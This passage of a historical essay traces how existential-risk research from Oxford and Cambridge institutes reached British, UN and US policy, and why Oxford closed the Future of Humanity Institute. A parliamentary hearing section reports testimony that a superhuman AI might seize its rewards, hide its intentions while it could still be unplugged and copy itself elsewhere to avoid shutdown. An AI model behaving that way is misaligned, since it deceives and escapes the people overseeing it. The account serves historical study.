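- **Adoption.** A government writes the idea into a strategy, law or budget. It may still have got the idea from somewhere else, and a sentence in a strategy costs much less than an institution with staff.

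### A chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser

On 19 November 2014, four months after *Superintelligence* came out, the British government published the first annual report of its Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport (Oxford Martin School, 2014). The accompanying evidence volume included *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter by Beckstead and Ord (2014). According to a notice at the front, the contributors come from outside government and their views aren't government policy. Readers can easily miss this when someone cites the chapter as a government report.

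Beckstead and Ord take the chapter's definition of existential risk from Bostrom, but replace his "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity". Their wording is closer to what a minister is responsible for, because under Bostrom's, intelligent machines that outlived us might count as survivors.

The documents also leave out posthumans and the settlement of other galaxies, but they keep two arguments that accompanied those ideas in Bostrom's early papers. The first is that the stakes are so large that even a tiny risk can be unacceptable. The second is that nobody can learn to manage extinction by trial and error.

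Beckstead and Ord give officials a calculation they can check, at least for natural disasters, whereas Bostrom had called his estimate of the total risk a subjective opinion. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be (499/500)<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 1.8%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. They repeat the calculation with *Homo erectus*, which survived for 18,000 centuries, and a risk of 1 in 5,000. They say this result is also below 2%. It is actually 2.7%, but the error doesn't affect the argument. They contrast these figures with President Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even.

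No such calculation is possible for AI, so Beckstead and Ord compare two attempts to find out what experts think. One is Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI authors. They warn against taking its figures at face value, partly because so few people replied and because building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. They also write that the median respondent gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance, but that figure was the mean. A few very worried people can pull up a mean, so the typical respondent was probably less worried than the chapter suggests.

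Beckstead and Ord also discuss a panel of about 20 leading researchers that met in February 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most of the panel were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and they suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Beckstead and Ord object that the panel included nobody worried about these outcomes and gave no reasons for its scepticism. Beckstead and Ord conclude only that a real risk cannot be ruled out, and that the government should include AI in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future problems.

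The first danger from AI that British officials mention is that it might give a single country "a decisive strategic advantage", and their example is a foreign power. Bostrom used the phrase in *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to make world domination possible, but he worried most about a machine having it.

### A side event at the United Nations

On 7 October 2015, Georgia's UN mission and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, held a side event at UN headquarters in New York, mainly about national plans for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute led a briefing on AI there. Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to address the UN General Assembly, which overstates the occasion.

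Accounts of the event differ in emphasis. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes Bostrom telling the delegates that "all the really big existential risks" come from human activity. Gizmodo concentrates on superintelligence and dates the meeting a week late. In UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), the organisers mention neither Bostrom nor superintelligence. They worry that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials, and their director spoke of a duty to prevent "deliberate misuse".

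UNICRI already had a new programme on the security implications of AI and robotics, which it introduced at the briefing, so the event didn't lead it to take up AI. By November 2016 it was promoting a Centre on AI and Robotics, and UNICRI (2016) listed the discussion with Bostrom and Tegmark among its activities. The briefing gave UNICRI two well-known speakers and Bostrom an audience of 130 people from more than 65 countries. But in its own record UNICRI described a danger from criminals, whereas Bostrom's best-known examples involve well-meaning programmers.

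### Evidence to Parliament

In 2016 the Oxford and Cambridge centres and two allied groups gave joint evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The report's chapter on ethics and law cites Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI several times. He told the MPs that nobody really knew how a program had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, that AI in hospitals would reduce patients' privacy, and that Britain led the world in research on such questions. The committee's list of key ethical issues includes testing, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, but not extinction.

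The MPs did mention two pieces of research from the field, but treated them as engineering. One was work by Google DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch", for which they cited BBC News. Armstrong had co-written this research, on safely interruptible machines, at FHI. The other was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The four groups wanted a commission like the one Baroness Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s, and the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Nesta, an innovation foundation, had also proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission, so the recommendation alone doesn't show whose idea the MPs followed. The MPs also thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field. When they published the report, their interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (WiredGov's *Government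 thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016)).

### A hundred proposals for Finland

Finland's foreign ministry paid for a report on what diplomats could do about existential risk. *Existential Risk* (2017) was written by the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped to choose three. The three were rules for research on cooling the planet artificially, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and more attention to existential risk in general.

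None of the three is specifically about AI, although the report describes superintelligence as a possible existential risk. Workshop participants often gave lower ratings to measures that addressed existential risk directly. The Future of Humanity Institute thought this might be due to the participants' expertise or the early stage of the strategies. Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule fourteen years earlier. A government was now paying for suggestions, but the final list included no rule for AI.

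The report credits Bostrom for its definition and for its chart of risks by scope and severity. The report's chart stops at "global", whereas Bostrom's 2013 version continues to risks that affect later generations. The report gives humanity a possible future of "a million years or more", which is tiny compared with the future in "Astronomical Waste". It presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99%, then warns against too much confidence in it.

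They also appeal to principles that governments already follow, for officials who don't accept that argument. Nuclear waste planners consider periods of up to a million years, and sustainable development means leaving future generations able to meet their needs, which an existential catastrophe would prevent. Officials can accept this reasoning without taking a view on how many people could live around other stars.

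### The pandemic and *Future Proof*

Covid-19 gave Toby Ord a much more receptive audience. *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into risk planning, repeated his estimates from *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He described these as rough personal estimates that other experts would disagree with.

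His plan, which would cost £8.26 million a year, called for eight small units in government departments to manage extreme risks, a new deputy national security adviser to supervise them, and an independent institute to check the work. The AI unit would have three civil servants and cost £260,000, about half as much as the unit for biological security. So the budget didn't follow his own estimates, perhaps because he knew what a government that had just been through a pandemic would accept.

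Ord also openly offered help, in evidence that Parliament published. Experts and philanthropists had identified three possible sources of outside money, worth about £5 million, and around 20 people were interested in working for the new bodies. The government would get the diagnosis, some of the funding and some of the staff from the same community.

In June 2021, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) made a wider case for preparing Britain for extreme risks. Its 11 authors came from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, and Angus Mercer, who ran the think tank, had been a policy adviser in a cabinet minister's office (Ord and Mercer, 2021).

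Six weeks later, in *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Mordaunt (2021) asked the public for evidence on a new resilience strategy. Sandberg says the speech mentioned *Future Proof* favourably. In its reply, the Cambridge centre welcomed the government's recognition of "catastrophic, complex, and existential risk" as a separate category (CSER).

The government's practical response is harder to connect to the report. When the UK Government answered recommendations on risk planning, it credited its improvements to the Boardman and Maude reviews on procurement and the running of government. A Treasury team was leading the work. The following year, the Institute for Government complained that an update to the resilience strategy, promised for the spring, had "yet to materialise".

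### Two documents from one day in 2021

Ord's most famous mention is in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021). On 22 September, Prime Minister Boris Johnson compared humanity to a 16-year-old and quoted Ord's line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". But the speech was about climate change, and Johnson mentioned AI once, as a way to produce more food.

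On the same day, his government published its National AI Strategy, in which it said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This is much better evidence of influence than the quotation, because the strategy used the field's own word, "aligned", identified the danger as a machine with the wrong goals, and came out 14 months before ChatGPT. But it promised little beyond assessing the risk, so the government had adopted the idea in words without giving it much money or staff.

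Sandberg reports that Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's staff on future generations and existential risk, and that he contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. The table classifies these early cases by the best evidence for each.

| Case | Best evidence | What officials took up |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Scientific Adviser's volume, 2014 | Contact | Published the advice without endorsing it |
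| UN side event, 2015 | Contact | AI as a tool for terrorists |
| Evidence to MPs, 2016 | Contact, with a possible match in one recommendation | Ethics, testing and a commission |
| Finnish report, 2017 | Contact, paid for by the ministry | Support for studying existential risk |
| Ord's UN work | Contact | Advice on future generations |
| *Future Proof*, 2021 | Contact, with former officials among the authors | Extreme risks as a separate category |
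| Johnson's speech, 2021 | Contact | A metaphor for climate change |
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Adoption in words | Non-aligned AI as a long-term risk |

Sandberg adds that several junior FHI researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology, but he doesn't name them or say what they worked on.

### "It could kill everyone"

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commons committee began another inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records the inquiry's first public hearing, on 25 January. The chair, Greg Clark, opened by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for the inquiry. The first witnesses were Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen. The witness list describes Osborne as an Oxford professor of machine learning and co-founder of a company, and Cohen as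 a doctoral student in engineering. It doesn't mention FHI, but Sandberg counts both among the FHI staff who spoke to Parliament.

Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI carried a particular risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". He compared training AI with rewards to teaching a dog tricks with treats. A bear in the woods, he said, would probably just take the bag of treats, and a machine powerful enough to seize control of its rewards would likewise no longer need to please anyone. It would then use as much energy as it could to protect its position, leaving none for people.

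Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI, asked whether people could "just pull the plug". Cohen answered that a machine much smarter than us would avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might copy itself to another computer. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic. Another MP, Aaron Bell, compared it to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen said that the CERN worry had disappeared when academics looked closely, but that the worry about AI hadn't.

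Cohen also answered Yudkowsky's old challenge. He thought "AI" was too vague a target for regulation, and suggested restricting only programs that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Programs that only predict, or that imitate people, could remain legal. Osborne was more worried about competition. He told the committee that Google had said it would accept more risk because of OpenAI, and that countries might regulate advanced AI as they had nuclear weapons.

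In an interim report that August, the committee put the "existential" challenge last in a list of 12 and suggested that if the danger was real, governments should deal with it as a matter of national security.

### From the statement to the summit

The British government's view changed quickly in spring 2023. Its March white paper on AI regulation was mostly about encouraging innovation and mentioned extinction only in passing. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI causes human extinction, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,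 two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of the three companies.

Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that within two weeks of the statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed steps towards global governance of AI. He said that the warnings were loudest "from the developers who designed it" and that the world had to take them seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the view of experts in general, although experts disagree about whether human-level AI would transform society at all, let alone destroy it.

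British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October and warned that, in the most extreme cases, people could lose control of a superintelligence. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet.

By then his government had set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million, to study the most capable models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay about the race to build "God-like AI". Several people connected to the field joined or advised it:

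- Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the advisory board. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute.
- David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped to plan its research.
- Jade Leung had worked in FHI's governance group and co-written *Future Proof*. She became chief technology officer of the institute that replaced the taskforce, and in 2025 the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

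This is strong evidence that people moved from academia into government, and Leung's move from an Oxford institute to a government post is the clearest example. But the taskforce also needed people who understood the newest models, and few of them worked for the state. The security services were involved from the beginning, and the taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

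At Bletchley Park in November, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Their declaration mentions problems of control and of "alignment with human intent", which would have been familiar to readers of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. It never uses the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence", so a government could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. It lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns, and also covers bias and privacy.

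Britain turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States created one within its standards agency. Their main job was to test models. Both governments committed money and staff to a remedy that the older literature gives reasons to doubt. In January Cohen had told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that tests would be of little use in finding out whether a machine would cause a catastrophe.

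### ChatGPT, famous scientists or the institutes?

ChatGPT's release surely made ministers pay attention to AI, but it doesn't explain everything they said about it. They could have concentrated on jobs, copyright or cheating in schools. The British government's March white paper, published months after the release, discussed AI at length without making the risk of extinction a priority. The 2021 strategy shows that some officials already had that risk in mind.

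The warnings from scientists fit the timing better. Hinton left Google at the start of May, and Guterres's speech suggests that he was persuaded by who was giving the warnings. Bostrom had made similar arguments at UN headquarters eight years earlier, but the organisers talked about terrorists afterwards.

These causes weren't independent, though. Hinton said recent progress in AI had changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people, so his warning was partly caused by the technology. Bengio had attended the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference in 2017. The statement they signed came from a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped fund.

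Most likely, ChatGPT led governments to seek advice, the scientists made one answer respectable, and the institutes and their funders had already developed that answer and prepared some of the people who could carry it out. Without the institutes, Britain would probably still have held meetings about AI in 2023, but "alignment" seems much less likely to have appeared in a declaration signed by both the United States and China.

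Stuart Russell, an invited expert, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in September 2023 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). The following February, the committee nevertheless concluded that fears of a threat to human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract the government from more immediate problems.

### The dispute over funded advisers

In autumn 2023 Politico published investigations of this network in London and Washington. It reported that people and organisations with ties to effective altruism had gained influence over Sunak's AI policy. It also reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of fellows working on technology in Congress and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy.

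The critics in these articles thought the advisers drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that rules some advisers favoured, such as licences for the most powerful models, would protect leading AI companies from competition. This suspicion had some basis, since Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and had personal connections to Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the fellows were there to promote the funder's agenda. Horizon said it provided expertise the government lacked and that the fellows worked for their host offices. Congress has relied on outside fellowships for decades, and scientific societies pay for many of them.

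Both sides can be right about the facts, because a funder doesn't have to instruct anyone if it supports a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns. The articles show who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but not whether the fellows affected policy. Showing that would require comparing offices with and without a fellow, or tracing a clause in a bill to the person who drafted it. If the aim was a licensing law, it failed, since Congress passed none in the two years after the articles.

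### From safety to security

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

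The British institute changed less than its new name suggests. In July 2025, five months after it put "security" in its name, the institute announced a £15 million fund to pay outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem that *Creating Friendly AI* had set out to solve. The American change went deeper, because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as a break with regulation.

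The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report treats loss of control as one risk among several, alongside misuse and effects on jobs, and explains that experts disagree about how likely it is. It makes no policy recommendations. Contact with the UN also continues. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review from the Cambridge centre published in May 2025, thanks an official at the UN's disaster-risk office for help with drafting.

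Official documents differ from the earlier writing on all four framing choices. Governments now describe the harm as catastrophe, which they can measure in deaths and damage, and rarely mention lost potential or the hope of becoming posthuman. They still recognise accidents as a cause, but usually mention them alongside deliberate misuse, which Yudkowsky had considered much less important. British and American officials have mostly chosen to test models that companies agree to share. They have adopted neither Hibbard's proposal for licences nor Yudkowsky's proposal to rely on a small group of brilliant programmers.

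The biggest change is in what counts as evidence, because officials can defend a decision more easily with a test result than with a thought experiment about an AI making paperclips. The old argument that an AI might deceive people has become a practical problem for testers, who need to know whether a model behaves the same way when it detects no monitoring. The UK institute now studies how well people can monitor AI systems.

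## What the closures show

In late 2023, around the time governments signed the Bletchley declaration, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI closed in April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty, closed in July 2025. These dates alone are not enough to conclude that Oxford rejected the study of existential risk just as ministers took it up.

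But FHI's trouble with the faculty began years earlier, and little of it concerned AI. Most of the evidence comes from FHI's side of the dispute, and Oxford has issued only two short statements.

### How FHI ended

Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse in 2018, when the faculty got a new chair. FHI also became much harder to manage that year. Open Philanthropy made its largest award to the institute, which launched a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship for doctoral students. Just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

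A participant told Ough that when staff listed threats to FHI in 2019, many of the entries concerned trouble with the university's administration, including a hiring freeze. Critics nevertheless joked later that an institute devoted to the future had failed to foresee its own end. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when he thought new rules were being introduced mainly to slow the institute down.

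The freeze began in late 2020 and covered hiring and fundraising. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it and Ough says the university did, a difference that matters for working out who wanted FHI gone. The hiring ban probably did more damage than the fundraising ban, because FHI hadn't spent much of its 2018 award and still had plenty of money. It relied on short contracts and a steady supply of new people, and it could now replace those who left only by negotiating an exception.

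Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed the university had designed these measures to throttle FHI's work. They may be right, but as one side in the dispute they were poorly placed to know the university's motives.

The practical harm is easier to establish. During the first wave of Covid-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day and provided analysis for officials from several governments. A donor offered to pay for medium-range forecasts covering the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. But some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and accepting it through the university proved too difficult, so the project never expanded.

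FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor. Ough gives no exact date for the approach, but staff told him it was badly received. That isn't surprising, since a donor was bypassing the faculty on behalf of people who already had a reputation for being difficult.

FHI's largest team, the AI governance group, left the university in 2021. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, saying that he delegated badly, was reluctant to spend time communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered it well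 meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

FHI had meanwhile moved to Trajan House, on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with GPI and several effective altruist non-profits. In 2022 it lost the ability to update its own website. Tanya Singh, who ran much of its administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that June. By then FHI had shrunk to the size it was when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours.

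### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter a document by Bostrom called "Apology for an Old Email". Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, had found a 1996 message from Bostrom to the Extropians list, presumably in the list's public archive. Bostrom heard that Torres would probably publish it and decided to do so first.

The subscribers had been discussing offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom, then 23, wrote that he had always liked "the uncompromisingly objective way of speaking". As an example, he wrote in crude terms that black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said that he didn't dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur in spelling out what they would hear. By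 his own account, he apologised on the list within 24 hours.

In 2023 Bostrom wrote that he "completely" repudiated the "disgusting" email. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. But he did not reject the idea that genes contribute to such differences between groups, writing that the question was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology. Critics also cited the email as evidence about longtermism, which is a separate question from why FHI closed.

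The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but it refused to talk to them because the institute's future was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

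By then the senior staff had considered several ways to save FHI. Bostrom could have kept control of the research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the physics faculty or left the university, but staff valued their connection with Oxford too much to want to leave. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough reports no evidence for this.

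The decision on contracts came a few months after Bostrom's return. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, at his desk in Trajan House and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Why Oxford closed it

At a farewell gathering, Toby Ord said that FHI's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If so, there may be no single reason for it. But the evidence for some of the proposed causes is much better than for others.

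Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. FHI's administrators jokingly made this amount of work a unit of measurement called "the Oxford". In a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy" and a growing "pressure to conform", and pointed out that most of his researchers weren't philosophers.

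According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Sandberg partly confirms this, attributing the unspent part of the 2018 award to the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring as well as to the freezes. A philosophy faculty mainly needs to employ philosophers and teach students. FHI wanted to hire people from many disciplines on short contracts, work with companies and run conferences, all quickly. Both sides seem to agree that the faculty could not run an institute like FHI, though they disagree about how hard it tried.

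There is also good evidence that FHI made things worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He left to run the Cambridge centre, so he was probably describing years well before 2018, and the new chair can't have caused all the friction. The offences Ough describes are small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges.

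The list of failures at the end of Sandberg's final report supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint. FHI "did not invest enough in university politics", Sandberg writes, and several times made serious mistakes with other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would take a message. He thinks FHI needed friendly insiders who could translate. He also says it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure with a more organised one as it grew. These admissions are more credible than his complaints about the faculty because he had no reason to invent them. Cotton-Barratt's letter is even better evidence because he wrote it more than two years before the closure and wanted FHI to survive.

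In the same pages, Sandberg advises anyone who wants to build another FHI to shield eccentric researchers from the university's bureaucracy as far as possible, and to give little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance or organisational politics. He adds, in brackets, that they should not ignore institutional politics. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice. Bostrom shielded himself as well as his staff, and by all accounts spent little time on relations with the faculty. This gave people the freedom to think, but it also meant that hardly anyone was looking after the institute's position in Oxford.

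Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty wanted widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's later donors attached fewer conditions than its early academic funders, so it had less need to publish in the way the faculty respected. Open Philanthropy's money may therefore have helped weaken FHI's position in Oxford while paying for its expansion.

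This explanation can be overstated, because FHI's researchers never stopped publishing in journals. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because they thought the line between inquiry and activism at FHI had blurred, and gave the example of a proposal for a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists recommend policies all the time, many of them far more controversial.

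The dates count against scandal as the main cause of FHI's closure, although most outsiders would probably suspect it first. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* put Torres's accusation in its headline and recalled both the email and the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. But the freeze began more than two years before anyone published the email. A commenter in the forum discussion, who had been consulted for a review of FHI's position in Oxford before the email came out, described relations as "already highly dysfunctional" by then. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not affected its decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

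The scandal over the email probably didn't start the conflict, but it may well have ended FHI's last chances of surviving it. FHI needed a college, another faculty or the vice-chancellor to rescue it, and few people would have wanted to take on an institute whose director was under investigation for racism. The scandal also kept Bostrom away for months when FHI had little time left.

The university told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures" for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It told Cherwell that this was a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason, although the word "structures" fits a dispute about organisation better than one about ideas. The review, the faculty's minutes and its correspondence with Open Philanthropy would be much more useful. Oxford is subject to freedom of information law,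 so historians may eventually see some of these papers.

### Four other organisations

Four related organisations fared differently over the same period. If FHI closed because of its subject, its methods or its host, others that shared that trait should have been affected too.

| Organisation | University | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed in April 2024 after 19 years | "Operational bandwidth", according to Bostrom |
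| GPI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed in July 2025 after seven years | None |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge | Still open, as part of a larger institute | – |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford until 2021 | Became independent | Escape from the faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | None | Turned from technical research to policy and communications | Fear that AI will arrive before anyone can make it safe |

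The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the most useful comparison because it shared a faculty, a building and a main donor with FHI, but operated much more like an ordinary academic department. Its closing page lists papers in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. GPI held 20 workshops, named annual lectures after an Oxford philosopher and an economist, and ran a training programme whose economics graduates went on to universities including Berkeley, Chicago and MIT.

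The faculty also seems to have treated GPI differently from FHI. In October 2023, when FHI had been under a fundraising freeze for about three years, Open Philanthropy granted GPI $3.1 million for operating costs. The money went through Oxford University and an effective altruist charity, so the university was still willing to accept Open Philanthropy's money for an institute in this field.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. When Ough published his book the month before, he could still cite it as proof that such an institute could survive the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed later than FHI but lasted less than half as long, so publishing in good journals evidently wasn't enough to keep an institute open.

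On their closing pages, FHI blames "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, whereas GPI gives no reason. There may have been no quarrel at GPI, or its staff may have preferred not to mention one. GPI may have lacked money, but the grant records show only that it had a large award less than two years before it closed. Its staff may also have found other work they preferred. William MacAskill, one of its best-known philosophers, is now at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no connection with the university.

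Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is in a much stronger position. Since 2023 it has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that work on AI. The institute was still posting new announcements on its website in July 2026, and it runs master's and doctoral programmes. FHI did no regular teaching, which Bostrom regarded as one of its attractions. Teaching takes time away from research, but it gives a university a reason to keep employing people after a grant runs out.

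CSER also has a more suitable host, an institute for technology and humanity, where it doesn't have to justify hiring a biologist to a panel of philosophers. It is smaller than FHI was at its peak, with 14 full-time staff when it wrote its own history, so it presumably makes fewer demands on administrators. Any of these differences might explain CSER's survival, but they occur together, so this case can't show which one mattered.

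The governance centre did well after leaving Oxford, and it is the closest evidence of what might have happened if FHI had left too. But the centre was a single team with its own leader, working on a subject in which governments would soon take an interest. FHI would also have needed a new host for research such as Sandberg's work on intergalactic settlement.

MIRI was never part of a university, so university obstruction cannot explain its change of direction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) write that the institute began the change in mid-2023 and announced it in early 2024. Before that, MIRI had mainly done technical research and field-building. Barnett and Scher now believe that humanity is on course to build systems far more capable than people, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s, without knowing how to give them safe goals.

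They consider four ways the world might respond:

- **A halt.** Countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, which Barnett and Scher call an "off switch", and later use it.
- **An American national project.** The United States races to develop advanced AI and tries to control it worldwide.
- **Light regulation.** Companies continue much as they do now.
- **Threats of sabotage.** Countries hold back one another's projects by threatening to interfere with them.

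Barnett and Scher think only the first avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, though they concede it would be difficult to achieve and would delay AI's benefits. Their document lists about 400 questions for further study, so MIRI still does research, but it now studies how to stop AI development more than how to build a safe machine.

One of the questions is how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium. Hibbard, an old critic of MIRI, proposed similar controls to a sceptical Yudkowsky in 2003. MIRI has since moved much closer to Hibbard's view that governments have to act. It now goes further than he did, because it wants governments to allow no superintelligent machines until researchers know how to make them safe.

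### What the cases have in common

The faculty's bureaucracy can explain why FHI closed and the governance group left. It doesn't apply to MIRI, and there is no public evidence that it closed GPI. Unconventional publishing could also explain FHI's closure, but if that were the reason, GPI should have survived. GPI's links to effective altruism might have hurt it, since Cherwell describes MacAskill as a friend of Bankman-Fried, but GPI stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed.

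A broader explanation, which the governance group's departure already suggested, is that people who study AI risk no longer need a university. As FHI points out in its closing statement, AI companies, government agencies and non-profits were all working on its topics by the time it closed. FHI's researchers could therefore find other jobs during the freeze, and MIRI could hope to influence the public and governments directly. Any quarrel with a university is also more dangerous to an institute now, because staff can leave rather than wait for it to end.

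The explanation is plausible, but it would fit about as well if CSER had closed too. It also doesn't cover why Oxford imposed the freeze.

Five organisations is a very small sample for testing this many explanations, and the cases aren't independent, because several shared staff, a host or a donor. Someone who already favoured one cause could find two or three cases to support it.

Interdisciplinary institutes also close for reasons unrelated to existential risk. In February 2026, University College London announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, a centre for the arts and humanities, that July because the institute was no longer financially sustainable (*UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*, Times Higher Education, 2026). A historian would need to know how long such institutes normally last to judge whether FHI's end was unusual. FHI began with three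 years of funding and lasted 19 years, which may be longer than most.

### The subject or the institute?

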